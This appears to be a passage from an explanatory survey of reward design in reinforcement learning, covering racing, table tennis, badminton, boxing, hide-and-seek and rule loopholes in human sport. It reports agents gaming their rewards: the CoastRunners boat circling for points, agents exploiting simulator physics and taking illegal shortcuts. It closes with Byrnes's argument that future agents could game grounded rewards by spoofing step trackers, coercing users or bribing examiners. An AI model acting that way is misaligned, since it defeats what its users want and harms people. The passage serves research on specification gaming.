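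Published papers contain errors of this kind. Knox and colleagues examined rewards from 19 papers on autonomous driving on ordinary roads, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. Thirteen rewarded behaviour that was supposed to help instead of measuring how well the drive went, and two more arguably did the same. For example, one reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Others encouraged staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight at all times.

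They recommend defining the true reward separately from any shaping, and changing the true reward only to measure the outcome better. By this standard, GT Sophy's designers had good reason to revise the collision penalties when drivers complained, because collisions are an outcome people care about. The penalty for tyre slip, by contrast, is shaping, because Sony AI describes it as an extra signal to speed up learning.

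### Asking a language model for the reward

Large language models can write the code for a reward. Eureka, a 2023 system, has a language model write a batch of rewards, trains an agent on each one, and then has the model improve the best. To choose the best reward, Eureka needs a numerical measure of success.

This measure can be a result from the rules, such as lap time in a time trial or the share of matches won. It doesn't need to be frequent, because the program uses it to compare finished agents, not to guide each step of their learning. Match results served the same purpose in Capture the Flag, but training there could only adjust the sizes of rewards that people had chosen, while a language model can add, remove or rewrite whole reward terms.

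A race result is not enough when the agent also has to drive fairly. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced the numerical measure with comparisons by a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. Their instruction was "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The method repeats these steps:

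1. A language model reads the instruction and a list of the data available from the game, such as car positions and speeds. It describes several reward terms in English, then writes code for them and chooses their weights. The program runs the code on random data and sends any errors back for correction. The model writes ten rewards in this way.
2. The program compares each reward with earlier judgements about pairs of agents and keeps the five that agree best.
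3. It trains an agent on each of the five rewards for a fifth of the usual time.
4. The vision-language model compares every pair of agents, using driving data and up to three minutes of video. It describes the driving in 15-second clips, and a language model reads the descriptions and picks the better agent. A statistical ranking of these choices identifies the best of the five.
5. A person watches the best agent and comments on it in plain words. The next request to the language model includes these comments, the agent's reward and a record of how each term changed during training.

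After four rounds, the researchers train an agent on the chosen reward for the full time.

The second step uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, a measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A reward that matches P out of n judgements about which of two drives is better has a coefficient of (2P − n)/n. Matching eight out of ten gives 0.6, and matching half gives 0. The measure takes little compute because it requires no training, but it depends on the quality of the judgements. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

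The filter probably did little to improve the Gran Turismo agents. Ma and colleagues found that it took about 100 judgements before the filter could predict which agents would turn out better. Each run collected ten judgements per round, so at most 30 were available for the last round.

The vision-language model agreed with ten people who knew the game on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the driving data.

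### How the generated rewards performed

Ma and colleagues ran the process ten times. They compared it with Text2Reward, an earlier method that writes and trains one reward per round, and with a version in which a language model gave the comments instead of a person. Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers.

The researchers tested each agent's conduct by measuring how long it touched other cars and how long it was off the course. They needed to measure time off the course because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. The researchers set a limit for each measure at the worst value from five newly trained GT Sophy agents, and counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

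| | Full method | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the conduct limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | All, by definition |
| Average finishing place better than GT Sophy's | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – |
| Average distance behind the leader (best agent for each method) | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m |

An expert human player averaged 549 metres behind the leader. The best generated reward produced a fast agent, but seven of the ten runs did not beat GT Sophy. A designer who used the method once would probably get an acceptable driver, but not one better than GT Sophy. Human comments made the largest difference to the agents' conduct. Without them, the rewards varied more in quality with each round.

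Like the original simulator, the conduct test doesn't identify who caused a collision. It measures time in contact, so an agent may fail because another car rammed it, or pass after briefly nudging a rival off the road. The agents also raced on only one track, in one model of car, and against built-in drivers, whereas GT Sophy faced stewards and expert human opponents in the 2021 events. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of sportsmanship than GT Sophy's record in those events.

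The language model mostly generated familiar reward terms. All the generated rewards the researchers analysed included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the course, and 59% had a term for overtaking cleanly. Only 15.5% had a bonus for crossing the finish line. More than half included a bonus for staying near the centre line, although racing drivers use the full width of the track. This bonus resembles the road-driving reward for staying near the centre of the lane, which Knox and colleagues gave as an example of shaping.

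How closely a generated reward resembled GT Sophy's hardly predicted how well its agent raced. The correlation between similarity and finishing place was −0.177. Because first place is the lowest number, this means agents with more similar rewards tended to finish slightly better, but similarity accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that human-written rewards are not necessarily the best. The comparison covers a narrow range, though, because every reward had the same basic components and the agents had finished only a fifth of their training.

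The effects of the weights are also hard to predict. The researchers took two rewards that had produced poor results and adjusted their weights until both matched the best reward almost perfectly on a sample of driving. One of the new agents improved, but the other gained places and collided more often. Rewards that match closely on recorded driving can therefore still lead to different conduct, perhaps because the agent reaches situations that the recordings did not include.

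The method produced an agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible, each from a new one-sentence instruction and in a single run. People judged that both agents followed their instructions. The method was more flexible than GT Sophy's reward in that a designer did not have to write new terms for each behavior.

### Expert time, computing time and judging

Fully training one GT Sophy agent takes about ten days on one powerful graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations. The game runs only in real time, so a faster computer cannot speed up the driving. The automated method trains 20 agents for about two days each, in four rounds of five, and then trains one agent for ten days. That takes about 50 days of processor time, five times as much as a single full run. If the agents in each round train at the same time, the whole process takes about 18 days.

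Human designers also need more than one training run. Wurman and colleagues had access to over 1,000 PlayStations by the end of their project, and each experiment used 10 to 20 for 7 to 12 days. They studied variations of the reward and the input data more thoroughly than any other settings. Ma and colleagues write that their method can replace "countless hours of expert reward design", but neither paper gives the number of hours, so the time saved is unknown.

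Judging the agents takes less work at this scale. Each run involves 40 comparisons, and a person who watched three minutes of each agent per comparison would need four hours. But the number of pairs grows quickly with more agents, from ten pairs for five agents to 1,225 for 50, and a vision-language model then becomes much more useful.

The automated method also required Ma and colleagues to make sure that the game data had clear names and explanations before they gave the list to the language model. The person who commented on the agents was one of the researchers, and so knew both racing and reinforcement learning. Comments from an ordinary player would better test whether someone without that training can specify a fair racing driver in words.

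## Table tennis, badminton and boxing: designed rewards for movement, points for tactics

GT Sophy learned to control its car and to race other cars from one combined reward. Some recent projects in table tennis and combat sports teach the two skills separately. The agent first learns to move, using designed rewards or recordings of people. It then learns tactics from the points, hits or knockdowns that the sport counts. The humanoid footballers of 2021 learned in a similar order, but they still received designed rewards for approaching the ball during matches. The newer projects drop nearly all designed rewards in the second stage.

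### Returning a ball in 2020

In *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gao, Graesser and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to return balls. The arm had six joints and could slide along two rails. The agent set the speed of each joint and of the movement along each rail 100 times a second. Each episode was a single throw. The obvious reward is 1 if the ball lands on the opponent's side of the table and 0 otherwise, which matches the task's goal exactly.

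An untrained policy can learn very little from this reward. The learning methods in the study estimate the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy would raise the average reward. An untrained policy hit about 2% of balls and returned none of them. Most small changes to such a policy leave the reward at 0, so the gradient is zero over much of the space of possible policies. The reward also doesn't depend on how the arm moves, so a violent jerk that returns the ball earns the same as a smooth stroke.

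The runs labelled "sparse" gave a reward of 1 for hitting the ball and another 1 for landing it. When balls were thrown only to the forehand side, an evolutionary search method returned 89% of them after about 23 million throws. PPO, the other method, reached 70% at best.

Gao and colleagues then added penalties for collisions, awkward arm positions and fast or jerky movement. With the best combination of penalties, policies trained by evolutionary search returned 96% of balls, and their jerkiest movements became about a third less jerky. The penalties also made the policies trained with PPO smoother, but the two larger PPO networks returned only 50% and 62% of balls, down from 70%.

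Covering the whole table was harder because the arm needed both a forehand and a backhand. With the rewards described so far, it returned 24% of balls on the forehand side and less than 1% on the other. Improving the forehand raised the reward sooner than starting on a second stroke. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, which changes the practice balls and the rewards as the agent improves:

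1. Balls land anywhere on the agent's side. The agent earns a reward for moving close to a forehand or backhand reference pose, whichever suits the ball, and a penalty for moving close to the other.
2. Balls land only near the left and right edges, where the right stroke is obvious. The pose reward becomes looser and depends on how long the arm stays in the correct half of its range before contact. A new reward depends on how close the return comes to the opponent's table, so a near miss earns more than a wild shot.
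3. The landing area widens in steps until it covers the whole side again.

The final agent returned 80% of balls, with almost equal results on the two sides. The order of the changes mattered. When the researchers introduced the near-miss reward at the start, the agent learned only one stroke. When they added it after the agent had learned two strokes, but kept the stricter pose reward, the agent began taking a backhand pose for every ball and moving its shoulder joint to reduce the penalty. The pose reward measured the distance between joint angles, which the agent could shorten without playing a forehand.

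A simpler design did better, returning 94% of balls. It used a fixed rule to predict where the ball would land, then chose between separately trained forehand and backhand policies. Gao and colleagues argued that this design would not extend to strategies that don't divide neatly into separate strokes.

### Dense rewards for an arm with muscles

Five years later, agents still needed detailed rewards to learn to move a body that was harder to control. *MyoChallenge 2025* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which agents controlled a simulated human arm and torso through 273 muscles. The agent had to grip a paddle and return a ball without an opponent, so the task tested movement but not tactics.

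The winning team, ActingAI, used a planner that predicted the ball's flight and calculated where the paddle should meet it, at what angle and at what velocity. The team's reward paid for following this plan as well as for the return itself:

| Purpose | Term | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Grip | Keeping the paddle's position in the hand; keeping its angle; closing the fingers | 1 each |
| Planned stroke | Paddle close to the planned position; paddle at the planned angle | 5 each |
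| | Paddle at the planned velocity at the moment of contact | 50 |
| Result | Hitting the ball; sending it towards a valid landing point; sending it near the centre of the opponent's side | 100 each |

Each grip and stroke term is 1 for a perfect match and decreases exponentially as the error grows, like the humanoid footballers' dribbling reward. An agent that keeps the paddle perfectly placed and angled for ten steps earns a reward of 100, the same as one reward for hitting the ball.

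ActingAI's agent returned every ball in the first phase, when the throws hardly varied. In the final phase, when the throws varied in speed and direction, it returned 64%, the highest score, although some of those balls may have been impossible to reach. The scores do not measure how much each reward term contributed.

LNSGroup, which finished third, reported that sparse rewards gave its agent too little information about which actions had helped, while dense rewards for following the planned stroke could teach the arm to touch the ball without returning it. LNSGroup's final reward included both. The team also failed to train one reliable policy for both strokes, so it used separate forehand and backhand policies, like the 94% system of 2020, but trained a classifier to choose between them by estimating which was more likely to succeed.

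### Choosing where to aim

*From Hitter to Player* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates movement from choice more fully. The player is a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. Before each stroke, the robot receives a landing target on the far side of the table. A planner calculates how the racket must meet the ball to send it there, and a learned controller moves the body.

The controller learned to hit from designed rewards. These covered the return and its landing point, contact quality, posture, recovery, and safety limits on joints and collisions. Another term rewarded a natural style of movement. The controller first practised with preset balls, then in simulated rallies against earlier copies of itself. The targets in these rallies did not depend on the opponent's position, so the controller could not learn tactics from them.

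To check that rallies were useful in themselves, Dong and colleagues gave another copy of the controller the same amount of extra training with preset balls. The copy trained in rallies returned more balls and placed them more accurately. Balls in a rally come from the players' own strokes and mistakes, which a preset range of throws does not reproduce.

The researchers then froze the controller and trained a selector to choose among nine target regions, once per stroke. Its reward had three parts:

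| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning or losing the point | +1 or −1 |
| Making a legal return | 0.02 |
| Landing the ball in the chosen region | 0.02 at first, fading to 0 over 2,000 training updates |

The last term gradually shrinks during training, as the wrestlers' movement reward did in 2017. No term rewards hitting to the corners, aiming away from the opponent or alternating sides.

The reward for legal returns is permanent and has no limit on the number of returns. With the selector's discount factor of 0.99 per stroke, an endless rally would earn a total of 2, twice the reward for winning a point. However, it would take 69 returns to match the reward for a win, and the results suggest that leaving the return reward unlimited did little harm.

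The researchers tested the selector in simulation against three fixed rules. All the players used the same frozen controller, so any difference came from where they aimed:

| Opponent's rule | Points won by the learned selector |
|---|---|
| Always aim at the centre | 88.9% |
| Aim at a random region | 81.9% |
| Aim at the region farthest from the other player | 73.1% |

If points were independent, a player who won 73.1% of them would win about 99% of games to 11. The third opponent is also the best test, because the selector had practised against the other two early in its training. A designer might well turn the advice to aim away from the opponent into a reward term, and the learned selector comfortably beat that strategy.

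The selector tended to aim away from the opponent. It also tended to aim away from its own previous target, which may force the opponent to change direction. Dong and colleagues found both tendencies by changing one input at a time, but they do not claim that either explains the wins.

The study did not train a player with a tactical reward added to the points. This would have been a useful comparison, because such a player learns its tactics rather than following a fixed rule. All the test points also came from one trained selector, so the small spread in its results does not show how another training run would turn out.

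The real robot won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. External cameras tracked the ball and the player. The robot did not also play this person with the simpler rules in place of its learned tactics, so the games show that the whole system works but not how much the learned tactics helped.

### Where to stand after a badminton shot

A simulator can also handle movement itself, so that the agent doesn't have to learn it. In *ShuttleArena*, a fixed program moves each badminton player across the court at realistic speeds. The agent chooses where to meet the shuttle, how to hit it and which of 25 positions to move to afterwards. It trains by self-play and is rewarded only for the outcome of the rally. The simulator also offers dense tactical rewards, but these were switched off in the study.

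The trained agents learned to choose where to move after each shot rather than always return to the middle of the court. After a short shot, for example, they moved towards the net to cover a short reply. To measure the value of these choices, the study kept each agent's shots but made it return to the centre after each one. Across five training runs, the average rating fell from about 1683 to 1429 on an Elo-style scale. An agent with a lead of that size would win about 81% of rallies.

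Part of that gap comes from a mismatch between shots and positioning. An agent that plans to move to the net may choose a shot that is unsuitable for a player who will be standing in the centre. Training a second group of agents that always return to the centre would show how much of the advantage remains once the shots have adapted.

ShuttleArena also helps its agents learn where to recover. Winning a rally normally gives credit to every choice that led to it, so a poor recovery can get credit that an excellent smash earned. ShuttleArena compares the estimated value of the chosen position with the average for the other 24 positions, assuming the same shot and the same reply, and uses a small part of the difference when updating the recovery choices. This leaves the reward unchanged but builds in the designer's knowledge that shots and recovery are separate decisions. An agent trained with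 this signal reached a rating of about 1660, compared with 1506 for one trained without it, but each rating comes from a single training run.

The choice of opponents also mattered. Agents that faced mainly recent versions of themselves stopped improving after about 3 million steps. When many older versions were added at that point, the agents kept improving until 5 or 6 million steps. These results, averaged over five runs, agree with the earlier wrestling experiments, where humanoids trained only against the latest opponent did badly.

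The agents played shorter rallies than professionals did in a sample of 4,055 match rallies, hit their shots closer to the sidelines and recovered nearer to the net. One likely reason is that simulated players hit exactly where they aim. A person who aimed as close to the line would often miss, so tactics that work in the simulator may be poor advice for people, even though the reward correctly records who won.

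### Hits and knockdowns in simulated boxing

A simulated boxer has to control its whole body while an opponent tries to knock it over. In *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to copy about two hours of recorded human movement, nearly all from one experienced kickboxer. The reward combined a score for matching the recorded positions, rotations and speeds with a score for general resemblance to human motion, minus a penalty for energy use.

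They then trained a second controller to produce these movements from a code of 64 numbers. Each code is a point on a sphere, and the controller turns it into an action that suits the fighter's current pose. From a guard stance, different codes produce jabs, crosses or evasive steps, but in the middle of a flying kick, nearly all of them produce a landing.

Tan and colleagues designed the training so that even a random code would produce a sensible movement. In 1,000 trials with random codes, 99.8% of the fighters were still standing after ten seconds. With two common alternative ways of encoding movement, the figures were 10.2% and 12.4%.

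A new policy learned to choose the fighters' codes through self-play, with rewards only for hitting the opponent and knocking it down. The fighters could learn from such rare rewards probably because a fighter that picks codes at random already throws punches and kicks, some of which land, whereas a table tennis arm that moves at random almost never touches the ball.

The bout also ended early if the fighters stayed far apart or if either one fell. Fighters that kept their distance therefore lost the chance to earn more reward. Like a reward for closeness, this rule encourages them to approach each other, but it gives no reward for simply standing close together.

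Two earlier projects supplied the rewards for comparison. *Neural Categorical Priors* (2023) rewarded boxers for facing the opponent, being close, moving and making contact. *SMPLOlympics* (2024), a collection of sports environments for simulated humanoids, also builds on learned movement. Its simple boxing reward combines the same kinds of terms with one for human-like motion. This is still a designed reward, because boxing judges don't give points for facing an opponent.

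| Reward | Behaviour that Tan and colleagues describe |
|---|---|
| Facing, closeness, movement and contact | Fighters often stood close together without clear strikes |
| The same, plus human-like motion | More realistic movement, but repetitive punching |
| Hits and knockdowns | Varied strikes, footwork and counter-attacks |

The first result resembles that of the wrestlers who kept receiving a reward for standing and never learned to fight. The boxers also receive a reward at every step for facing their opponent and staying close, whether or not anyone throws a punch.

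The evidence for boxing is much weaker than for table tennis. The comparison is based only on watching the fighters, with no hit counts, win rates or matches between fighters trained on different rewards. Varied fighting is also not necessarily effective, since a fighter that repeats one good punch might beat a more varied opponent.

### Where the design work went

Tan and colleagues write that their method reduces the need for complex reward shaping. That is true of the fighting stage, but the earlier stages have their own rewards and took most of the computing time. Training the humanoid to copy the recordings took about 24 hours, learning the codes took another 12, and learning to fight took 8. Someone also had to perform the stances, strikes and defences for the 502 motion-capture clips, except for a few minutes of boxing taken from an existing collection.

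The simulated fighters may also have learned some tactics from the recordings, which include 35 clips of combinations and counters and 70 of defensive moves. A fighter that slips a punch and hits back may be using a sequence that the kickboxer performed, though it still has to learn from the reward for hits when to use that sequence.

In table tennis, the designers' opinions about tactics partly moved from the reward into the set of available choices. Dong and colleagues' selector can choose only where the ball should land. It cannot choose to hit harder or add spin, and its serve always goes to the same target. Within those limits, points determine which choices are good, so no bonus can introduce the designers' mistaken beliefs about tactics. But the agent cannot learn a useful tactic that needs a different kind of choice, however long it trains.

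Separating the stages makes the work easier to reuse. Dong and colleagues could use one controller to test four ways of choosing targets, and a designer could try another reward for tactics without teaching the robot to hit again. Reuse depends on keeping the same body and range of strokes. Tan and colleagues applied their method to simulated models of two real robots, where it again produced human-like fighting, but they have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

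## When a game's own rules or score reward the wrong behaviour

Points work well as a reward in table tennis because a player who wins enough of them wins the match. Many video games keep a score that is less closely tied to winning, and an agent trained on it can get very good at raising the score without getting good at winning. This happened to the StarCraft agents that raised their running score while missing chances to attack. The best-known case comes from a boat-racing game.

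### A boat race that the agent didn't need to finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for moving round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well a boat raced. They had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

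The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than any boat could by completing the course normally.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a racer hits 60 targets in a two-minute race. A boat that circles the lagoon every five seconds hits 72 in the same time, 20% more, and can keep going until the episode ends. The football agent of the 1990s exploited its bonus for touching the ball in the same way.

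Accounts of the case classify the reward differently. DeepMind (2020) calls it a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which accompanies a textbook on AI and values, treats the score as a proxy for winning. According to OpenAI, the researchers added nothing to the game's points. But someone at the games company had chosen what earned points, and the targets probably helped draw players round the course. This scoring worked for people, who already knew they were in a race.

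Rewarding the CoastRunners boat for finishing first would not have encouraged it to circle, though an untrained boat might have finished too rarely to learn from that reward. The example is a good reason to distrust in-game scores, but weak evidence against rewarding the race result.

OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. Each method adds information missing from the score, which is that people enter a race to finish it. The researchers thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. They were less sure about learning from other games, because an agent that had learned from racing games that driving off the road does little harm might assume the same where the consequences were worse.

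### Hide-and-seek: a faulty reward or a faulty simulator

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used a reward much closer to the aim of the game. They trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

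At each step, the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. The one designed term was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across. Agents earned nothing for using boxes or ramps, but they learned to use both:

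| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million episodes |
| 3 | Seekers push ramps up to the shelters and jump in | About 75 million episodes later |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 10 million episodes later |
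| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | After about 380 million episodes in total |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | After stage 5 |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Quanta Magazine reports that they never saw box surfing coming.

The same reward kept producing new skills because each team's progress gave the other a new problem. The new skills also depended on a suitable arena. Without walls, one hider and one seeker reached only two stages. The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. When Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five of these, such as counting hidden objects and building a shelter round a cylinder, the agents beat both comparison groups on three of the tasks, but not by much.

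OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, warned that agents often exploit a simulated environment in unintended ways. Packt Hub lists four examples from the project. To separate errors in the reward from errors in the simulator, imagine correcting the physics, leaving the reward alone, and checking whether the behaviour would still pay:

| Behaviour | Would it still pay with correct physics? | Source of the error |
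|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes | No. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them | Simulator |
| Hiders remove ramps from the play area by abusing contact physics | No | Simulator |
| Seekers run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upwards | Probably not | Simulator |
| Hiders take a box and run away endlessly | Yes. A hider who is far enough away is hidden | Reward, before the boundary penalty |

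The boundary penalty, which works like the limits children agree on before they play, fixed the last problem. Changing the reward would be a clumsy way to fix the other three, because the agents were hiding and seeking as intended. A reward based purely on results doesn't stop agents from exploiting errors in the simulated physics, and a robot that had learned to rely on those errors would fail in the real world.

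Whether surfing counts as an error also depends on what the researchers wanted. Baker and colleagues list it both as a stage of progress and as an example of agents exploiting inaccuracies in the environment. They wanted to see how much complexity competition could produce, and surfing added to it, whereas someone training a warehouse robot would have seen only a bug.

A variant of the game had neither fault. The seekers earned 3 points for each of 50 food pellets they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. For the first half of the episode, only the hiders could move. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

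The rules allowed players to push opponents who couldn't move. The trick did not depend on unrealistic physics, and the reward had measured the right thing, since the food was safe. Penalising hiders who went near the wall did not prevent the trick. When the penalty applied only after the preparation period, the hiders trapped the seekers and then left. When it applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers away with a long box, which took twice as much training to learn.

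### Own goals and deliberate defeats

Human players also find such loopholes. *When Sports Rules Go Awry* (Kendall and Lenten, 2016) collects cases from many sports in which the rules had unwanted effects. One of the strangest is a 1994 Caribbean Cup qualifying football match between Barbados and Grenada.

Barbados needed to win by two goals to go through, and otherwise Grenada would. The organisers had also decided that every match must have a winner. A draw led to extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted double. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. The possible outcomes were then:

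| Final score | Margin for Barbados | Team that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados 2, Grenada 1 | One goal | Grenada |
| Barbados 3, Grenada 1 | Two goals | Barbados |
| 2–2, then Barbados score in extra time | Two goals, because the goal counts double | Barbados |
| 2–2, then Grenada score in their own net before extra time | One goal | Grenada |

Barbados tried to score a third goal, failed, and deliberately scored an own goal. This made sense because, if each team scored once every 45 minutes on average, Barbados would have had about an 11% chance of scoring in the last five minutes, but about a 37% chance of scoring first in 30 minutes of extra time. Grenada quickly realised that a goal at either end would now send them through, so Barbados had to defend both goals until the whistle. Barbados then scored the winner in extra time.

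An agent rewarded for winning the match would have protected its 2–1 lead, while one rewarded for qualifying should have done what Barbados did. Both rewards come directly from the rules, and they conflicted because the match was part of a larger contest.

The same conflict led officials to disqualify eight women from the badminton doubles at the 2012 Olympics. A Chinese and a South Korean pair, both unbeaten and already through to the quarter-finals, met in the last match of their group. A second Chinese pair had finished second in another group, so the loser of this match could not meet them before the final. Kendall and Lenten write that both pairs seem to have preferred to lose. Another South Korean pair then tried to lose its own last match, against an Indonesian pair. Officials found the four pairs in these two matches guilty of "not using one's best efforts to win a match".

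Badminton's rules thus included a safeguard that would be hard to write as a reward, because somebody has to judge whether a player is trying. FIFA has made similar judgements in football. It did not punish Barbados for its own goal, because the team was pursuing the best result available under the rules. In 1998, an Indonesian player scored a deliberate own goal so that his team would lose to Thailand and face an easier opponent in the semi-final. FIFA fined both teams and banned the player from international football for life. A program that only counted own goals would treat the two cases alike.

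Sometimes officials punish conduct that no rule forbids. In 1979, the cricket team Somerset ended its innings after one over, having scored one run, because it would still reach the next round if it lost narrowly enough. The captain had checked beforehand that this was legal. The governing body expelled Somerset from the competition anyway, by 17 votes to 1.

### Rules are designed too

Kendall and Lenten point out that athletes mainly want to win, while administrators also want to entertain spectators, make money and develop the sport. Administrators therefore write rules much as a designer writes rewards, to get the behaviour they want from people with a different aim. Lenten and Winchester found that this can work in Super Rugby, a league that gives teams bonus points for reaching certain margins or numbers of tries. The bonuses changed how teams played in the last eight minutes in the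 way the administrators had hoped.

Rule-makers also have to correct their mistakes. Australian football made 51 rule changes in the two decades after it set up a rules committee in 1994, up from 17 in the previous two. One change in 2006 let players restart play sooner after the opponents scored a "behind", which is worth one point. Kendall and Lenten believe this encouraged defenders to concede behinds on purpose. Hawthorn did so 11 times in the 2008 Grand Final, which it won, and the league restricted the tactic the following year. GT Sophy's designers similarly had to correct their collision penalties, but they could run a new trial in days instead of seasons.

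Changing a game's rules does not always fix a bad incentive. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany took an early lead against Austria, and both teams then stopped trying to score because a 1–0 result would put them both through. Since then, the last two matches in each group have started at the same time. But at the 2004 European Championship, Denmark and Sweden still knew before kick-off that a 2–2 draw would put them both through whatever happened in the other match. They drew 2–2 and denied any collusion.

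A sport's rules have been tested for years, but only against human players, so copying them into a reward function does not reproduce everything that makes the sport work. Football never needed a rule against rolling along the ground to reach the ball, because people run faster than they roll, but the simulated humanoids of 2021 did roll. Human sport also has referees, who can stop a player the first time something unforeseen happens. A simulator without referees leaves gaps that agents can exploit, as some Gran Turismo agents did by taking illegal shortcuts.

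### The case for rewards from the environment

These cases bear on a much broader argument about how to train AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook on reinforcement learning, want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Learning from human examples has limits. Most of the data that could improve a strong system is already in use or soon will be, and new discoveries are not in it.
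2. Human ratings have limits too. If an expert rewards an action before seeing what it leads to, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues.
3. "Grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, avoid this limit because they measure what an action actually did.
4. The world is full of such signals, including exam results, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels.
5. Users can steer an agent by influencing which signals it is rewarded for.

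Games support the second premise well. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, and the table tennis robot did better with learned targets than with the sensible-looking rule of aiming far from the opponent. The limit matters less for an agent that is still well below human level. AlphaStar, for instance, needed human games throughout its training.

CoastRunners is a problem for the third premise. The boat did hit those targets, and the score recorded the hits accurately. A grounded reward measures something that happened, but that may not be what the user wanted.

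"Grounded" also means something different from "rule-given". Silver and Sutton's list of signals includes distance, speed and energy consumption, which designers often use in rewards. A drone's progress reward would therefore count as grounded, even though a designer wrote it. Human opinions can also count if they report an effect. A person who eats a cake and says it was good gives a grounded reward, while an expert who approves the recipe does not. On this view, a steward who rules on a collision after watching what followed is closer to the person who ate the cake than to the expert.

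### What games have that other tasks may lack

Silver and Sutton accept that success in games did not carry over easily to the real world. They describe games and other simulated tasks as "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards", and real problems as open-ended, with many rewards that seem ill-defined. Games also make it cheap to try again. It is useful to take these advantages separately, because some tasks outside games share them:

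| | Chess | Formal mathematics | Helping someone learn Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed world** | The agent can only make legal moves | The agent can only submit steps to a proof checker | The agent may affect the learner, the teachers and the exam |
| **Agreed measure of success** | Checkmate | A valid proof of the stated theorem | An exam mark, which covers part of what the learner wants |
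| **Cheap repetition** | Millions of games | Millions of proofs | Months or years for each learner |

Formal mathematics is close to a game. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof system. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Designing a strong material in a simulator is less like a game. The agent can try many candidates easily, but it might exploit errors in the simulation, as the box surfers did, and a measure of strength leaves out cost and toxicity.

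The cases above show that even games can lack one of these conditions. CoastRunners had no single agreed measure of success, since its score and its finishing order could rank players differently. The hide-and-seek arena was closed, but its physics contained mistakes. The football match in Barbados's group was not closed, because its result mattered beyond the match.

### A reward that the user can adjust

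Silver and Sutton acknowledge that maximising one fixed signal would not seem to produce an agent that does what its users want. They propose instead that a neural network calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination.

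They call this bi-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent maximises a reward made from measurements. At the upper level, a second process changes that reward to make the user more satisfied. This way, a little human feedback could guide a lot of practice.

This could plausibly fix the problem in CoastRunners, because a user who saw the boat circling in flames would complain, and the network could then shift the reward from hitting targets to finishing the race. Two of the systems for games already do something similar. In Capture the Flag, match results adjusted the agents' rewards, and in Gran Turismo, a person's comments improved the automatically written rewards.

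The Decoder reports two further safety arguments from Silver and Sutton's paper. Agents that act in the real world could learn to notice unintended consequences and adjust. Real-world steps such as medical trials would also slow them down. The delay would give people a chance to spot a bad reward, but it helps less with tasks that an agent can do entirely on a computer.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes researches how to give agents of this kind safe motivations. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that they could become very powerful but denies that Silver and Sutton know how to control them.

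He first argues that the proposed rewards can be gamed. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. The same problem occurred in CoastRunners, but here the agent is more capable and its environment is less closed.

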